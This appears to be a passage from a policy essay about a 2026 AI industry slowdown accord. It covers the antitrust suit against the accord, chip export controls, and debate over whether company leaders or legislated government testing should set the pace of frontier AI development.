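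An agreement about speed would also have been legally risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less or improve their products more slowly, because customers then pay the same for something worse. To an outsider, a safety agreement could look much like one of these agreements. The southern railways that changed their track width together in 1886 planned the change through a price-fixing cartel, four years before Congress passed the first federal antitrust law.

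Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the same companies committed to regular meetings under the accord. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company could obey it without making an agreement with the others.

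A joint slowdown by American companies would still leave out China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected cooperation with Beijing around the time he announced the accord, despite progress at a summit with President Xi. However, Amodei mentions that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

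### Control through chips

Governments can exert more control over AI than over most software, because AI needs scarce chips and enormous data centres. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, contrasts this with the government's failure to control encryption. Encryption programs could run on ordinary computers, so officials had nothing physical to restrict.

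Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

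That would be a delay of about six months per release, much longer than Anthropic's six weeks. But Moonshot is behind the American companies, so delaying it wouldn't by itself delay the first appearance of a new capability. The delay would give those companies a longer lead, which they could use to do more testing or to go faster. Chip controls determine who can build and how soon, but have little effect on how carefully they build unless the government attaches safety conditions to the licences.

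California's law on safety frameworks applies to some of the most capable developers in the world, and few other states have as many frontier developers to regulate. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### Whether company heads should decide

Karpf, who doesn't want the AI industry to police itself, believes Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". He points out that Amodei's proposals, made when Anthropic was ahead, all benefit the company, and he expects it to revise them if they get in its way.

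Karpf is also sceptical of outside evaluators whom no law requires. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who sits beside its engineers on a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the company collapsed.

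Other critics think a slowdown could benefit the companies that propose it. EconoTimes' article suggests that it might delay stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chips could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. The leaders could also concentrate on earning back what they have spent, and would have an excuse if their models stopped improving. The last suggestion looks weak now, because METR's measurements in November showed rapid improvement. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

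The companies answer that they are asking for public rules that would bind them too. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, an understandable request after the Pentagon dispute.

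Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has made a similar request. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would draw on the industry's expertise but keep authority over the requirements.

This is a good answer to Karpf's worry about revision. Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause, but it couldn't unilaterally weaken a law. A law is a poorer answer to the charge of self-interest, because a rule that binds every company can burden some far more than others. If testing costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. Amodei's proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

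A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Airlines gain when regulators ground careless competitors, and so do passengers. We would learn more about Anthropic and Microsoft from how they respond if legislators accept their proposals and then add provisions they did not ask for. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants "robust legal liability" for developers. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, says the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively. A company that still supported the law with those additions would have a stronger claim to be acting in the public interest.

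Karpf's objection is also about who has the right to decide, and a well-designed proposal doesn't settle that. Seven unelected founders control most of the votes at one leading AI company. The president is elected, but his policy on this issue doesn't obviously match what the public wants. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow down.

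American voters cannot choose a president with a different policy until November 2028. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of tasks that AI models can complete will have doubled about six more times by then.
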